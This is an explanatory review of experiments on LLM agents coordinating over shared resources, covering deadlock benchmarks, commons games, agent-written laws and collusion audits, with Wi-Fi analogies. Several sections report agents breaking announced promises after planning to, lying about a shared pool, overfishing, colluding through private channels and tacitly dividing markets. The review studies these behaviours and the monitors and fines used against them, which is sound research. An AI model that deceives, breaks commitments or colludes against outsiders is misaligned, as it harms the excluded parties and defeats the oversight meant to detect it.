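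Two other changes did not help. Agents that remembered the last three steps deadlocked in 85% of games, and agents that remembered the last five deadlocked in 90%. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari removed the stated goals from the prompt and left only the rules of the game, every game deadlocked and no agent ate.

Each remedy was tested in only 20 games, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%, and the 5% result represents a single deadlocked game. All the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room for improvement.

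### Two diners who never eat

The ordering rule had the lowest fairness score in the table, 0.41, because two of the five diners never eat. Diners 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, and diners 2 and 3 do the same with theirs. The benchmark always gives a contested fork to the lower-numbered diner, so diners 1 and 3 lose every time. In a hand calculation over 30 steps, diner 2 eats ten meals, diners 0 and 4 eat six each, and diners 1 and 3 eat nothing. These counts exactly reproduce the published throughput (22/30 = 0.733) and fairness score.

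The rule prevented deadlock but starved two of the five diners in every game. This was mostly because of how the benchmark settles ties, and giving a contested fork to whoever has waited longest would easily fix it. The three-round conversations produced fewer meals but were fairer, with a score of 0.69. Comparing only deadlock and throughput would not show this difference in fairness.

### A changed conclusion, and newer models

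The first version of *DPBench*, from February 2026, was more pessimistic, concluding in its abstract that communication does not solve the problem "and can even increase deadlock rates". It had tested only messages that arrived a step late. With these messages, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% and Claude's from 55% to 60%, while Grok's fell from 70% to 60%. Each rate comes from 20 games, so only GPT-5.2's change is hard to attribute to chance, and even that is borderline.

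The revised version added the longer discussions and credits them with the improvement. It also reports that agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, compared with 29 to 44% in the first version. Nearly a quarter of the announcements still didn't match what the agent did, even though no diner had a reason to mislead the others. (Broken promises are a bigger problem when an agent can profit from them.)

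Newer models still get stuck. In a follow-up, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, ran 30 games per model with five diners, who took turns in random order and sent no messages:

| Model | Deadlocks | Meals per game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
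| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

Each diner had five turns and needed three of them for a meal, so the diners at a table could eat at most five meals in total. The rates are not comparable with DPBench's, because the turns, the actions and the prompt all differed. This prompt told each agent to eat as much as possible and did not mention the group. But taking turns should have made the game easier, since each agent saw the current state of its forks before it moved.

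Mistral's agents usually avoided deadlock but never ate, which shows that a low deadlock rate can be misleading. They still scored 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the study's scoring formula gives a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this score, but its deadlock rate did not improve.

### Dividing work without messages

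Identical agents can also coordinate without talking if something distinguishes them. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that see the same scene and have different public labels, such as "leader" and "follower". In their test, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. They choose simultaneously and can't exchange messages. In competitive games, an agent collects a target only if the other chooses a different one. In cooperative games, both must choose the same target in the same step. Mixed games contain both kinds of target.

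Yuan and colleagues call the difficulty a "symmetry trap". Identical agents collide when they should separate, and whatever drives them apart also separates them when they should meet. Their method has each agent work through three questions:

1. Do the labels already assign the work, or are both agents free to take the same targets?
2. Does each target need both agents at once, only one agent, or several stages in turn?
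3. Given the answers, how should the whole team divide the work, and which part belongs to this agent's label?

For example, both agents might sort the remaining balls by name and follow a fixed rule, so that neither has to guess what the other will do. If each ball needs one agent, the leader takes the first and the follower takes the second. If each ball needs both agents, they both take the first.

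With 150 games of each kind, and the model Qwen3.5-35B running both agents, the success rates were as follows:

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the other agent | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The agents averaged 71.1% on predicting the other agent, compared with 99.6% on Theory of Scene. In competitive games, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

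Theory of Scene needed the labels to succeed reliably in competitive games. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents identical descriptions and turned off the randomness in the model's output, it succeeded in 0.7% of these games. Naming the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. The success rate in cooperative games was 100% with or without labels, since the agents only needed to agree.

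The paper also calculates how well agents can separate by chance. If both choose among *K* targets with the same probabilities, they pick different ones with a probability of at most

1 − 1/*K*

With eight targets, the limit is 7/8. The agents take two targets at a time, so the next three limits are 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2. The chance of four successes in a row is at most the product of these four limits, or about 0.27.

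That limit is less severe than it looks, because the games allow ten steps rather than four. Two agents that pick randomly from the remaining targets, and pick again after each collision, would finish about 98% of competitive games in time. Most of the language-model methods did far worse, just as most models at the dining table did worse than random players. Random choice fails in cooperative games, though, because two agents would need 36 steps on average to collect all eight targets.

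A short program could probably match Theory of Scene in DivvyBench, because the scene includes each target's type. The program would sort the list, send both agents to the first shared target, and otherwise assign one target to each agent. Theory of Scene should be more useful where nobody has marked which jobs need one agent and which need two. In the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents share single-use stations, agents using it made 3.67 dishes per game, compared with 3.09 for agents that predicted each other.

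Agents that reason differently get some of this benefit automatically. When one agent predicted its partner and the other simply chose the most useful action, they succeeded in 97% of competitive games, a higher rate than when both agents used the same method. Neighbours' devices from different manufacturers might therefore avoid some collisions, but would also find it harder to settle on the same choice.

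Labels could also help Fan and colleagues' access points when they can't negotiate. The lead access point already has a distinguishing label, so a standing rule could give it the odd slots and its neighbour the even ones.

### A model that writes the protocol and a checker that attacks it

Someone still has to write the rule, and for most shared resources there is no textbook answer. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have a language model write the protocol before the agents start work:

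1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the resources they share and the messages they may send.
2. It writes out each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to program code.
3. A conventional program, the TLC model checker, searches every order in which those steps could occur for one that ends in deadlock or another fault.
4. If the checker finds one, the model receives that exact sequence of events and repairs the protocol. The search then starts again.
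5. Once the checker finds no more faults, each agent's steps go into its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock that is not in the plan. (A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource.)

In one faulty protocol, a software developer holds the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a test program holds the build server while waiting for the repository. In the repaired version, neither ever holds both resources at once.

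Xia and colleagues tested a model on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. Its first protocol passed in 30 of them, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Each final check took less than a minute. The model solved the dining philosophers problem on its first attempt with three, five and seven diners, using an ordering rule for picking up forks. So a language model can write a correct solution to deadlock, even though several models acting separately may fail to apply it.

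The researchers then had GPT-5-mini agents carry out the tasks in four ways, with 432 runs of each. The table counts deadlock together with livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

| How the agents coordinated | All goals met | Deadlock or livelock | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol and monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% | 62 |
| Checked protocol in the prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% | 70 |
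| Mediator controls all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% | 53 |
| Chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% | 203 |

Agents that could only chat did worst on every measure. More than three in five of their actions failed because another agent was already using the resource. But they had no locks or protocol, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of free text from the effect of missing tools. The agents also ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might coordinate better through chat.

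The mediator caused the fewest deadlocks but left many tasks unfinished, because it could not adapt when an agent's tool failed unexpectedly. The monitor let the agents work around such failures.

In a separate test of the checker's contribution, Xia and colleagues kept the monitor and compared protocols that had passed the check with versions that had failed it. Across 15 tasks, the protocols that passed had less deadlock and livelock (14.1% versus 31.1%) and higher average completion (82.1% versus 72.6%). The benefit was greatest when they deliberately made tools fail, because faults in a protocol often appear only after a retry or an unusual delay.

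This approach avoids the delay of live negotiation. The language model does its slow work once, before the agents need the resource, and the agents can then use the resulting protocol for as long as the task stays the same. The model can also turn a description in ordinary language into a new rule, which hand-written rules can't do.

The check covers only a simplified model of the task, with short message queues. The monitor doesn't enforce the order of an agent's steps, so an agent that departs from its instructions can still cause a deadlock, which is how the remaining 8.8% arose. The checker also doesn't test for starvation, so it would pass the odd-even rule in DPBench, under which two of the five diners never eat.

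A system can also look for deadlocks while it runs. In *SyncPlan* (2026), a coordinator gives each agent a plan with explicit waiting steps, such as "wait until your teammate arrives". Software checks for deadlock at every frame of the simulation, and the coordinator writes a new plan whenever the software finds one. This can catch deadlocks that nobody foresaw, but it requires a coordinator that can see what every agent is waiting for and change the agents' plans. Neighbours who own separate devices may not want to give anyone that power.

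## Agreements over a common stock that do not hold

The diners in DPBench sometimes broke their word although they had nothing to gain from it. A shared stock, such as airtime, fish or stored energy, gives each party a motive to do so, because a party does best by taking more than its share while the others keep to the agreed limits.

### A promise about airtime, made once and made repeatedly

Some agreements need no enforcement. In the five-slot example, an access point close to its neighbour gains nothing by sending in the neighbour's slot, because both packets fail. But an access point can gain by breaking an agreement on how long to wait before sending, because the one with the shorter wait gets the channel more often.

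Suppose access points A and B promise each other to wait equally long. The table gives invented figures for the airtime each gets per 100 milliseconds. Waiting and collisions use up the rest.

| | B keeps its promise | B shortens its wait |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A 45, B 45 | A 20, B 65 |
| A shortens its wait | A 65, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

The promise doesn't change what A and B get from each choice, so if they meet only once, A does better by breaking it whatever B does (65 instead of 45 if B keeps the promise, 30 instead of 20 if B breaks it). The same holds for B, so both end up with 30, although both could have had 45 by keeping the promise.

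If they meet repeatedly, B can respond to a breach by shortening its own wait from then on. A then gains 20 once and loses 15 in every later round. If another round follows with probability *δ*, A can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later rounds, so keeping the promise pays when

15 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 20

or when *δ* is at least 4/7, about 57%. Neighbours who share a channel for months are far above that.

The threat fails if both know which round is the last. Nothing deters a breach in that round, so a breach in the round before it puts no future cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The threat also fails if B can't tell a breach from bad luck. For example, B's share of the airtime may have dropped because a third network has moved in.

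### A lake that doubles every month

Most experiments on this problem with LLM agents build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each round stands for a month:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it freely.
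3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and nobody catches anything again. Otherwise, the game continues for up to 12 months.

Starting with a full lake, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, the lake has 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty it. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tons a month.

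An agent can still gain by breaking the agreement once. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The lake then refills only to 80 tons, and to get it back to 100 the group has to catch 30 tons the next month instead of 50. If they share the cut equally, each agent catches 4 tons less that month. Over the two months, the agent that broke the agreement gains 6 tons and the other four lose 16 tons in total.

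Most 2024 models emptied the lake, often in the first month. No model sustained the stock for all 12 months in more than 54% of runs. Agents overused the stock more when they could not discuss it, so discussion helped, but not enough for most models to prevent collapse.

Newer models do better on average, but results vary widely between them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran the fishery with eight recent models and added a rule that an agent starves if it gets less than 7 tons in a month. The lake lasted the full year with at least one survivor in 72.5% of runs, and with nobody starving in 52.5%. The published figures for all five GPT-5.4 Mini runs are consistent with every agent taking exactly 7 tons every month. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents emptied the lake in under three months on average.

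How a prompt describes the agents' relations also affects how well they manage a common stock. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told groups of three agents that they were all on good terms or all on bad terms. The friendly groups managed the stock clearly better in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, some models did better with friendly descriptions and others did worse.

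### Misjudging the stock

An agreement can fail even when everyone means to keep it, because the agreed amount is too high. Piatti and colleagues found that agents preserved the stock much better when their prompts included what would happen if everyone took the same amount. For example, an agent about to take 12 tons would learn that 40 tons would be left if everyone did the same. The improvement suggests that many agents had not worked out the consequences, but the added information is also a moral argument and may have led some agents to take less for that reason.

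Agents also drain a stock by giving too little weight to later rounds. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents drew on a shared energy reserve at night. Each had to maintain its own electricity supply and could store energy privately, contribute to the reserve or cut part of its demand, but the agents couldn't communicate. The reserve refilled slowly when it was nearly empty or nearly full, and fastest in between.

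GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' requests averaged 21% above it over the first 12 rounds, so on average they hardly held back. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, which reduced the agents' own later supply.

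Self-interest alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish planners would sustain the reserve if each valued the next round at 95% of the current one. The language models behaved more like planners who cared much less about the future. Because the models had no chance to agree on limits, the experiment doesn't show whether a conversation would have corrected the mistake.

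### Taking more on purpose

Other agents take too much although they can do the arithmetic. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles after each of 12 rounds, again without talks. In three versions, one agent had more power than the others. The table counts the runs in which the pool lasted, for six models with five runs each:

| Version | Pool lasted 12 rounds |
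|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 27 of 30 |
| A "boss" sees the others' choices and moves last | 14 of 30 |
| A "king" moves last and may take everything left | 7 of 30 |
| The king also announces the pool's size and may lie | 4 of 30 |

Equal agents did well without conversation, but they have less incentive to overuse the pool in this game than in GovSim. Each agent also earns a quarter of whatever stays in the pool, so an agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75.

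Borah tested the models' reasoning separately. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet as king it took 96% of what was left and ended the game after one round. When kings lied about the pool, o4-mini could detect every false figure in the test, but its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average. Detecting the lies was of little use to the other three agents because they could not stop the king. In the runs Borah illustrates where GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool from running out, the king held back until the last round and then took a large share, as expected from the airtime example when the last round is known.

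One greedy agent can also cause a shared stock to collapse, even when the agents talk to each other. In *Social Priors* (2026), five copies of a reference model kept the GovSim fishery going for 12 months in all five runs. When a copy from the study's "antisocial" training condition replaced one of them, the fishery failed in all 15 runs, after 3.7 months on average.

These experiments show which agents overused the stock, but not whether they had planned to break their word. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished planned breaches from unplanned ones. Five agents played six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, read the other agents' announcements and then moved. A breach was premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement.

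GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick broke between 0 and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the game. In the games with the most breaches, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the model's private plan. However, in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches were planned in advance, so it mostly changed its choice after reading the announcements. In a fishing game, Claude broke 95% of its announcements in the first round and 41% in the last.

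A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), seems to contradict this. Models broke public promises in 56.6% of one-round scenarios, mostly for their own benefit, but their reasoning usually didn't mention that they were breaking a promise. The results may differ because the experimenters assigned those promises to the agents. What a model writes is uncertain evidence of its intent, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

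Not every breach is harmful. In a game where five diners split the bill, Llama's agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing expensive dishes and then ordering cheap ones, and they earned 2.99 points each. GPT-5.2's agents broke 97% of theirs by ordering expensive dishes, and they earned 2.00 points each.

### Why large groups do worse

The temptation to take more grows with the size of the group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as code for a game in which each player takes either a modest or a double share of a common stock. By their formula, one player who takes double from a full stock lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. The player's immediate gain, relative to a modest share, is the same in both groups.

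The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. Some had asked for strategies that serve the group and others for selfish ones. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the population achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, these figures fell to 19% and 15%. The strategies could not communicate or recognise individual players, so nobody could single out a cheat. Neighbouring access points might be able to do so.

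### Announcements that people and models read differently

An announcement can also fail because the parties understand it differently. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as talk without consequences. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An access point that takes "I'll leave you slot 5" as a promise could lose out in the same way to one that means it as a forecast.

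In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini competed for industrial capacity while using up a shared natural stock. Each turn, they could announce whom they would attack next. These announcements turned out false 44% of the time when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. The paper counts every false announcement as a lie, but some agents may have changed plans as their neighbours' holdings changed.

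Most false announcements were threats that an agent didn't carry out, or carried out against a different target. Promises of peace followed by an attack were only 0.4 to 2% of all announcements. Even unreliable announcements seemed useful to the group. The stock ran out in 40% of runs without announcements and 7% of runs with them, although fewer individual agents survived with them. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, the stock never ran out.

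An agent may also promise something it lacks the tools or permissions to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes this from breaking a promise later. For example, an access point might promise to leave a slot free when its software has no setting for that.

None of these experiments varies how precisely an agreement is worded. The announcements that Shi and colleagues and Bhandary and colleagues studied named a specific move or target, so there was little to misread. The evidence is therefore good that agents misjudge stocks, that they take more on purpose, and that models differ in whether they treat an announcement as binding. It is plausible that vague wording also breaks agreements over a stock, as with a car that promises only to "slow down", but this is untested.

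### Laws that agents write as code

Rehm's main experiment turns talk into a fixed protocol. After each month's catch, the five agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. The program can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between personal accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. A law then goes through four steps:

1. Software runs it on a copy of the current situation and rejects it if, for example, it creates fish from nothing. The author has two chances to repair it.
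2. The agents receive a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects.
3. They vote, and a majority enacts the law.
4. The law runs automatically every month until the agents repeal or change it.

By default, the software takes back anything an agent catches above its limit, so the agent gains nothing from a breach. In the airtime example, this would mean cutting A's 65 back to 45.

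The comparison groups could talk in the same way but couldn't make laws, so the experiment separates enforceable rules from conversation. Each agent needs 7 tons a month, or 35 for the group. The percentages show how often the group lasted 12 months with nobody starving, in 40 runs each:

| Lake | Sustainable catch per month | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
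| Shrinks to 65 tons | 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

In the full lake, laws helped most where talk had failed, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 0% to 80%. But Mistral Small 4's rate fell from 60% to 20%, and after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons, the average gain could be due to chance.

A programmer could have solved the full-lake case with one line of code that limits each agent to 10 tons. The total catch would then never exceed 50 tons, and each agent could still take the 7 tons it needs. Rehm did not include such a baseline. The self-written laws therefore show that agents can sometimes produce a workable rule, but not that their rule is better than one a person would write.

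### The laws that voters rejected

When the lake shrinks to 56 tons, it supplies 28 tons a month, exactly enough for four agents. No limit on catches can then feed five for long, so the group has to save fish early, find another supply or lose a member.

Agents often proposed removing someone, but they rarely passed such a law. The table covers all 2,171 proposals from the three lakes:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
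|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Sharing fish or savings | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the list of effects | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Some of the rejected removals were not sensible. In the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named the agents to remove would have removed two or more at once, although removing one early could have been enough. Agents facing removal voted yes 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes 18% of the time.

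Rehm then took a law from one of the runs and changed only whether the removal happened at once, with the victim's name on the ballot, or in a later crisis. Approval was 8.3% for the immediate version and 54.7% for the deferred one. Two thirds of those who voted on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Instructions also had a large effect. In a similar test with the smallest lake, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest.

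When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every removal law took effect, but the group avoided starvation in only 15% of runs. Longer reasoning before proposals and decisions raised the rate to 27.5%, always by reducing the group's size. A treasury that started with 100 tons also raised it to 27.5%, almost always with all five agents alive. The treasury could cover the monthly shortfall of 7 tons for 14 months if the agents passed a law to share it out.

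### What enforcement repairs

Enforcement works best against deliberate breach, since an agent can't keep what it takes above its limit. It doesn't help when the limit is too high, because the software enforces wrong limits too. The trial run before the vote catches some promises that are impossible to carry out.

Writing a rule as code also settles its meaning, but the voters may not know what that meaning is. In one run, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed an emergency law, describing it as a "fair lottery" over who could stay. The program instead sorted the agents by how long they had been in the group and gave priority to the newest. All five had probably been there equally long, in which case the program kept whoever came first in its list. The law passed by three votes to two and removed four agents, including the one that proposed it. Of the runs with majority voting, no treasury and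 no extended reasoning, this was the only one in which the group survived the smallest lake without starvation.

Such laws depend on software that monitors every catch and can take fish back, and on members who accept its authority even when a majority uses it against them. Neighbouring access points have no equivalent. Airtime can't be returned once used, so a penalty would have to reduce the offender's share of later rounds, and a device that both owners trust would have to measure the breach and impose the penalty.

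## Agreements that serve some agents at the expense of others

An agreement can do harm even when everyone who made it keeps it. If two of three neighbours agree to share a channel between themselves, the third may hardly get to transmit. Such a deal is collusion if the two gain at the third's expense. Agents coordinate the same way in collusion as in desirable cooperation, so we have to look at who loses to tell them apart.

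### Three access points, with and without an outsider

Suppose access points A, B and C always have packets waiting. In a close layout, any two packets sent at once both fail. In a row, B stands in the middle and interferes with both neighbours, while A and C are too far apart to disturb each other. The table gives the share of time each spends on successful transmissions:

| Layout | Schedule | A | B | C | Total |
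|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | All three take turns | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Close | A and B take turns, C is left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Row | A and C send together, then B sends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Row | A and C send all the time | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the close layout, the total is 1.0 whether or not C is left out, but in the row, leaving B out raises the total by a third. A and B can exclude C without jamming it, by leaving no gaps between their packets. C listens before it sends, so it never finds the channel idle.

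An access point can also be starved of airtime when there is no agreement. *Fairness issues in a chain of IEEE 802.11 stations* (Ducourthial, Khaled and Mottelet, 2011) describes three pairs of Wi-Fi devices in a row, all following the ordinary rules. The outer pairs reached 1.55 Mb/s each, almost as much as the 1.59 Mb/s a pair gets with the channel to itself. The middle pair had to wait for both neighbours and got 0.04 Mb/s. Giving every pair half the time would have lowered total throughput by about a quarter.

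Agents may even starve a neighbour because their instructions reward it. Fan and colleagues set their agents the goal of maximizing total throughput, and in the row, silencing B does that best. A and C would then be doing what their designers asked, and the fault would lie in the goal. In *Effective Static and Adaptive Carrier Sensing* (2016), the settings that maximized total throughput starved 65% of 500 simulated links, compared with 42% for a method that adapted to local conditions.

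Publishing each access point's share would reveal the exclusion in both layouts, but not whether a deal caused it. To determine that, an auditor also needs to know what the outsider would have received without the deal.

### Measuring who bears the loss

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for teams of LLM agents that are supposed to work towards a common goal. The agents schedule meetings, move patients and supplies between hospitals, or divide up software tasks. They talk for several rounds before each makes its choices. Every combination of choices has a known score, so software can calculate how the score would have changed if an agent had chosen differently.

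The audit uses three quantities:

- The overall loss is the score of the best joint allocation minus the score the team achieved.
- An agent's own loss is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice.
- The insiders' advantage is the outsiders' average loss minus the insiders' average loss.

Suppose A and B have a private channel, C and D don't, and each agent takes one software task. These are invented figures:

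| Agent | Points earned | Best it could have earned alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (insider) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (insider) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C (outsider) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D (outsider) | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The insiders lose 0.5 points on average and the outsiders lose 3, so the insiders' advantage is 2.5 points. The team earned 26 points. If the same unclaimed task is the better option for both B and C, the best allocation gives that task to C and earns 32 points, so the overall loss is 6 points.

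This measure works less well for a shared channel. In the close layout, when A and B occupy every slot, C can't gain anything by changing its own choice, because its packets would collide. The measured loss is therefore zero for all three, and the overall loss is also zero if the goal is total throughput. An audit of access points would need a different measure, such as the share each would get under ordinary back-off.

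### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The prompts didn't mention collusion or present the channel as anything special. In a second version, the researchers told the two agents to maximize their combined reward. They ran nineteen models on ten problems each and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. A language model also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

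| Change from the public-channel runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' advantage rose | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Collusion rating rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to be above or below zero, 11 or more would be above zero about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time.

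The paper's significance test also gives no reliable evidence that the private channel changed who gained, although the channel did reliably change what agents wrote. Without the instruction, the insiders' advantage rose by 0.31 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, *p* = 0.25). The rating of the messages rose by 0.51, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even the change in the messages may be fairly innocent. In one example message in the paper, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. On one of the three rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this extra room from that of secrecy. A second public channel for the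 same two agents would help separate the two effects.

A follow-up with 50 problems did find an average advantage of 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30) for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers picked this model because its advantage was already high in the first test, and they treat the result as exploratory.

### Plans that did not match actions

Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Across models, a larger rise in the collusion rating was not associated with a larger advantage, with or without the instruction. Agents running on Kimi-K2 planned to collude but gained little from it, even when they chose first and better tasks were still free. An auditor who reads only the messages would therefore accuse agents that did no damage, but the results alone aren't enough to tell a secret deal from luck, especially after a single run.

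The hospital test shows that the team's total score is also not enough to detect these agreements. Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour their own group without lowering the joint score. Groups that included the agent in charge of moving supplies usually gained an advantage, while the overall loss stayed at its normal level. Groups of only department agents had fewer options and did worse. An access point that wins the channel and decides whom to invite has similar power.

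### Sellers with an optional chat

In the hospital study, researchers told the agents to favour their group. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers would collude without such an instruction. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. An agent could trade one lot per round, at the midpoint between the seller's price and the buyer's. Each seller could message the other sellers every round in ten sessions, but the sellers could not communicate in another ten.

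With the chat, sellers discussed their pricing plans, asked for more than $90 and moved closer together in what they asked. But the results in the market were modest:

| | With chat | Without chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06–92.87 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |

The sellers tried to collude, but on average they didn't profit from it. The average price with the chat was barely above the competitive price, and the intervals overlap. The sellers also earned less in total with the chat than without it, although that difference could be due to chance. At these prices, the profits correspond to roughly 43 trades per session with the chat and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Higher asking prices apparently prevented so many trades that buyers and sellers both lost.

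The experiment tested only two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. When Claude ran the sellers, they compromised more readily with buyers. The researchers did not run longer sessions, in which sellers might have learned to profit from a price agreement.

Spectrum auctions could face the same problem if bidders can talk to each other. The agents in Abognah and Basir's spectrum market could not.

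### Dividing a market without messages

The risk of collusion remains even when agents cannot send each other messages. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms chose how much of two products to make in each of 50 rounds. The firms could not communicate and didn't know how many rounds there would be. They saw past prices, quantities and profits, and each kept written notes for itself.

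In the main version, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of its units on sale. If each firm maximizes its profit for the round, it makes both products. About 73 units of each product then sell at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, each earns 1,800, but buyers get only 60 units of each product and pay 70 a unit.

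A firm could break this silent arrangement by making some of its rival's product, which would earn it about 200 extra in that round. If the rival then did the same and both went back to competing, each would lose about 356 in every later round. As in the airtime example, staying out of the rival's market is more profitable if the game is likely to continue.

In a run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and buyers' benefit was about 27% lower than under competition. Firms that had left a market never returned. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents understood the threat of retaliation, but an agent that repeats whatever has been profitable could behave the same way. Several of the six models they tested divided the markets, though fewer restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

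This is the closest published parallel to dividing radio channels, but the effect on outsiders is different. Two access points that keep to separate channels interfere less with each other, which benefits their users. The division becomes harmful when the two occupy all the usable channels and leave none for a third network. Nobody has tested whether LLM agents on access points would do this.

### What the remedies achieved

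Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the market experiment with newer models and tried two remedies. One was a written ban on collusion in the prompt. In the other, ordinary code watched how far the firms had specialised. It issued warnings, then took 35 to 100% of a round's profit as a fine, and could suspend a firm. The table sets these beside the remedies from the other two studies:

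| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban | Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and fines | Runs with severe market division | 50% | 5.6% |
| Overseer who reads sellers' messages | Average trade price | $90.52 | $86.24 |
| The same, with sellers under pressure for profit | Average trade price | $96.26 | $96.16 |
| Monitor that makes private deals public | Insiders' advantage | 3.80 | 0.42 |
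| Shared record of agents' availability | Agents that believed a false claim | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

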